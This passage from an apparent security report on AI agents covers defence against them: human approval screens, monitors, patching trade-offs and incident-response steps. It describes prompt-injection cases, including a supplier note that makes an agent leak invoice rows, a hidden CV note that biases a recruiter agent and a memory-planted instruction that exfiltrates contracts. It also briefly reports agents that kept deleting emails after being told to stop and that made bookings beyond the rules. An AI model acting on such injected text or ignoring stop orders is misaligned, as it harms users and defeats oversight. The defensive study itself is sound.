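Planted weaknesses probably matter most for the adaptive worm. In a real network, vulnerable machines are mixed with well-protected ones, and the worm would spend much of its time on targets it couldn't take over. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, $p$ would be about a tenth as large, and slower clean-up might be enough. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the density of flaws was artificial. Zero Energy shows that the newest models can find routes that nobody planted. However, no published test has combined these models with a worm, and the models are not openly available to run on stolen machines.

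The absence of defenders also favours the attacker, though perhaps by less than expected, because real security teams can miss intrusions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had its own teams attack two critical infrastructure organisations to test their defences. The teams gained control of the main network accounts at both, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a company can't assume that its security team is effective. A useful next test would run the same attack with and without a working security team and compare how far it gets.

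The simple epidemic model can mispredict outbreaks because it ignores the layout of the network. It assumes that every agent has about the same number of contacts and meets the others at random. In practice, an assistant that coordinates a whole department may message 200 others, while most agents message only two or three. A model based on the average could predict that an outbreak will die out, even though infecting the coordinator would start a large one. A single agent between two groups may instead act as a bottleneck, as one did in the mind virus experiment. A company can map which agents can contact which others and put the strictest limits on the best-connected ones.

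The model also treats all agents as equally susceptible, but the experiments found large differences between language models. Suppose half of a company's agents can't catch a certain infection and the rest catch it with probability 0.32. The average is still 0.16, but if the susceptible agents mostly talk to one another, the infection will spread much faster among them than the average suggests. A company that uses one language model everywhere may be almost immune to one attack and fully exposed to another.

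These experiments did not test this last possibility, which involves systems that depend on the same model. In all three studies of spread, an infected machine or agent had to reach the next one, directly or through something it recommended. Common-mode failures, such as those from a faulty update to a shared model, can occur without such contact. Cleaning up one company faster would not help the others, so the epidemic model doesn't describe this case.

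The researchers also did not test cascades through infrastructure, such as from a power company to a hospital. These depend on physical connections, backup supplies and people's decisions, none of which the experiments included. Researchers could study such cascades by connecting simulations of both organisations, introducing a failure in one and measuring what happens in the other. They could study common-mode failure by giving the same faulty update to several separate simulated companies and counting how many fail together, then repeating the test with different models.

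## Studies of operators: human control and incident response

Most of the laboratory networks had nobody defending them. A real company has people who can refuse an agent's request, notice an intrusion or disconnect a machine, and its threat model often relies on them. Recent experiments suggest that people let many harmful actions through even when the system stops to ask permission. How well they catch these actions depends a good deal on the information in the request.

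### Approving an agent's request

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through suppliers' invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Following an instruction injected into one supplier's note, the agent copies the full invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't tell from the request that it breaks their totals-only rule.

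*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
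| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People with the ordinary prompt were formally allowed to refuse every harmful request, but they approved more than half. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of about 8 percentage points could be due to chance. The arrangement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests on both screens that gave more information.

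Careful review also takes time. An employee with 100 requests a day would spend about 27 minutes on them with the ordinary prompt and 55 with the consequence screen. Harmful requests are presumably much rarer at work than in this experiment, so employees would have less reason to stay alert. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends partly on time, fatigue and their trust in it.

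Where software can check a rule, blocking the action may work better than asking about it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When the monitor could block actions, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

A company could also reduce the number of requests by having users set standing rules. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those a model referred to them. A third wrote rules in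 advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

When asked about an action that went too far, the group that decided on everything approved it 40% of the time, the group with the model 46%, and the group that wrote its own rules 67%. The last group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so it had mostly postponed the decision. All three groups reported feeling in control, so a company can't judge its safeguards by whether employees feel in control.

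Some approvals were not mistakes. For example, about 90% of people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have found the call helpful. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the random assignment, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

### Noticing a compromised agent

With an approval request, people at least know that there is something to decide. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people notice a problem while busy with something else. Its 303 participants each completed three tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made a recruitment agent favour a particular candidate. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

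Of the people who saw only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every reply and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the output was suspicious. Only 2.7% of participants correctly described the attack. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall rates.

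Technical knowledge didn't seem to help. With the disclaimer, 6.8% of IT professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6% of other participants. The difference is too small to show that experts do worse, but a company shouldn't assume its engineers will catch a manipulated agent. Li and colleagues think people concentrate on finishing the task and have little attention left for the agent's behaviour.

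*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes a study in which ten security specialists judged deceptive threat reports genuine as often as authentic ones, though ten people are too few for a reliable rate. The paper also calls human oversight the most proposed and "least evaluated" part of responsible AI in this field.

### Deciding in seconds

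A control room operator may have little time to judge a recommendation. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave participants seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

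In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those trials include ones in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who can't do a task have little basis for rejecting bad advice about it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways, and the surveys took place three years apart.

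The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because the measure counts anyone who didn't change their answer, apparently including people who were already right.

In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people relied more on AI when they were short of time, which seemed to make wrong advice more harmful. But the AI also seemed to offset some of the harm that time pressure does to unassisted work. Taking the AI away in an emergency could therefore make decisions worse overall.

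### Making approval a real check

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they help when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the whole task. In the grid control room, an operator could write down a preferred switching action before the assistant displays its own, then see the current load readings next to the recommendation. This would work for planned maintenance but might take too long during a disturbance.

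People can be useful reviewers under suitable conditions. In the legal work studied in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and reviewers using the AI generally did better than either the reviewers or the AI alone. A reviewer can check each recommendation against court documents, while an employee who sees only "Send report.csv?" has nothing comparable to check against.

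A company can test how well its reviewers catch AI errors by planting some. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), researchers gave 167 security analysts a queue of 25 emails to sort. They changed some of the AI's verdicts on malicious emails to "not malicious" and attached a justification that fitted the email. A company could similarly plant errors in a few of the office assistant's requests each month. The share that employees catch would be more useful in a threat model than the words "human approval required".

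Approval also matters less if someone can undo the action. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. If a booking system holds such changes for an hour before they take effect, people have a second chance to notice them.

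### Patching against the clock

People also have to respond to flaws before attackers use them. When a supplier releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites Google's finding that criminals now use language models and agents to do this. A patch can therefore help attackers reach customers who haven't installed it, just as advisories helped the adaptive worm.

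Installing a patch immediately has its own risk, because it may break something. Suppose an attacker has a chance $h$ of exploiting the flaw on any given day. If a company spends $d$ days testing the patch first, the chance of an attack in that time is

$$1 - (1 - h)^d$$

If an unpatched system has a 2% chance of being exploited each day, spending a week testing the patch carries a 13% risk of exploitation. If AI raises the daily chance to 10%, the risk over the same week is 52%. Testing first, which used to be prudent, can then become more dangerous than patching immediately, even though the patch is as likely to cause an outage as before.

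A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this problem. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the US for more than four hours on the 13th. JPMorgan Chase had banking delays on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems on the 17th.

Nobody has shown that these outages were linked. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues, the government and most of the companies said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The case for a connection with AI is strongest for the NSA. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and their discovery led to an urgent alert in October. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed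 the NSA's outage to the patching that followed, saying some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The NSA said the network went offline during scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with his account.

If Clayton is right, the NSA was still patching weeks after the alert, and even then the work caused an outage. To patch safely within hours, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises, a company needs a quick way to test a patch on a few machines and remove it if it fails. Its threat model should include a failed patch as a separate threat.

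Breaches that get past these defences can last for months. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, from IBM's 2025 report. IBM sells security services, and its report covers organisations that had suffered a breach, not a random sample of companies. The figure also combines detection with containment. Still, it suggests that for many victims, who may take months to find an intruder, it hardly matters whether the break-in took 15 hours or 15 days. The attacker's speed matters most to companies that would have caught a slower attack in progress.

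### What an AI incident plan adds

An ordinary incident plan covers who takes charge, how to isolate a machine, how to restore it and whom to notify. All of this still applies to AI systems, but the plan needs some additions. Suppose the office assistant has been copying contracts to an outside address because of an instruction that an attacker planted in its memory. The team could respond as follows:

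1. Withdraw permissions. The team revokes the assistant's access to mail and documents instead of telling it to stop. Yan describes an agent that began deleting a safety researcher's emails and kept going when told to stop. The team also has to cancel saved approvals, or the assistant may keep using them.
2. Preserve prompts and logs. Before anyone restarts the assistant, the team copies its context, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls, and the version of the model. An agent can respond differently to the same prompt, so running the task again may not reproduce the failure.
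3. Isolate memory and retrieval sources. The team copies them as evidence, then disconnects them from every agent that uses them. Otherwise another assistant could pick up the same instruction.
4. Roll back. The team returns to a model, standing instructions and tools that it knows to be safe. Changing the model alone would leave the planted instruction in memory. A company that rents its model also depends on the supplier to keep an earlier version available.
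5. Contact suppliers. The model's supplier may have records that the company lacks, and other customers may need a warning. The company should find the right contact beforehand, since Piao and colleagues found that many AI vendors have no channel for reporting flaws.

The team first withdraws the assistant's permissions because this stops further messages without destroying evidence, whereas switching off the assistant could erase its current context. The team then has to deal with what the assistant has already done, for instance by notifying customers whose contracts leaked.

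### Official advice and actual practice

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) covers most of these steps. The directorate wrote it with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The next table compares some of its recommendations with evidence from practice.

| Recommendation | Evidence from practice |
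|---|---|
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | People approved 24–55% of harmful requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues |
| Monitor agents continuously and flag unusual behaviour | Anthropic took two months to detect and report its model's false police tip |
| Isolate agents and limit their permissions | None of the public OpenClaw configurations in the AgentWorm study had the critical controls switched on |
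| Keep full logs that agents can't alter | Public sources on the incidents in the Agent Incident Registry rarely show whether a safeguard worked |
| Write and test procedures for a compromised agent | Little direct evidence either way |

This evidence comes from individual cases, experiments and public records, so it shows that there are gaps but not how common they are. A survey asking companies when they last practised their AI incident plan and how long they took to revoke an agent's permissions would be more informative than one asking whether they have a plan, because a company can have a written plan that it has never used.

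The guidance is sound but hard to apply in full, because it makes more than a hundred recommendations without ranking them. It also has much more advice on vetting suppliers beforehand than on working with them during an incident. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an assistant that reads customers' contracts. A company that deploys one anyway could begin with permissions and logs, because the rest of incident response depends on them.

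In one of the guidance's examples, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it does, deleting evidence that investigators would need. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person reviews any request to delete them. They also recommend using STPA to analyse agent systems.

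### AI on the defenders' side

AI also helps defenders find flaws, as it did with PHP. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the security company Calif used AI to find a flaw in Java, and Oracle then released a fix. Whether this helps depends on how quickly customers can install the fixes. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than repairing them.

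Sorting alerts is another promising use of AI. Security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate, and most are false alarms. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI systems that had to gather evidence on each alert before deciding whether it indicated an attack. The systems missed attacks mainly when they failed to retrieve enough evidence. Asking a model to review its own work in the same context sometimes introduced new errors.

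The researchers therefore built a system that must state its conclusion explicitly, have it reviewed in a separate context, and have stronger evidence to close an alert. The share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%, and the reported scores imply that about 95% of the alerts it classed as attacks were real attacks. These results come from replayed data. A larger share of its warnings would be false in a live queue, where real attacks are much rarer.

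Evidence from working security teams is harder to interpret. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that analysts used on real alerts. They chose which alerts to give it, and its reasoning influenced their conclusions, so their agreement with it doesn't show that it was accurate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work.

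AI could still act quickly when a mistake would do little harm. In the grid example, the longest delay came from getting a supervisor's approval, which faster analysis would not have shortened. A company could let a defensive agent suspend another agent's permissions immediately if a person can restore them and the company can manage without that agent for a while. A person would still have to decide whether to delete data or shut down equipment. The defensive agent would also need limits, since an attacker who controlled it could use it to disable everything else. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentions live monitoring, logs of agents' actions and a way to halt them in its advice on such agents.
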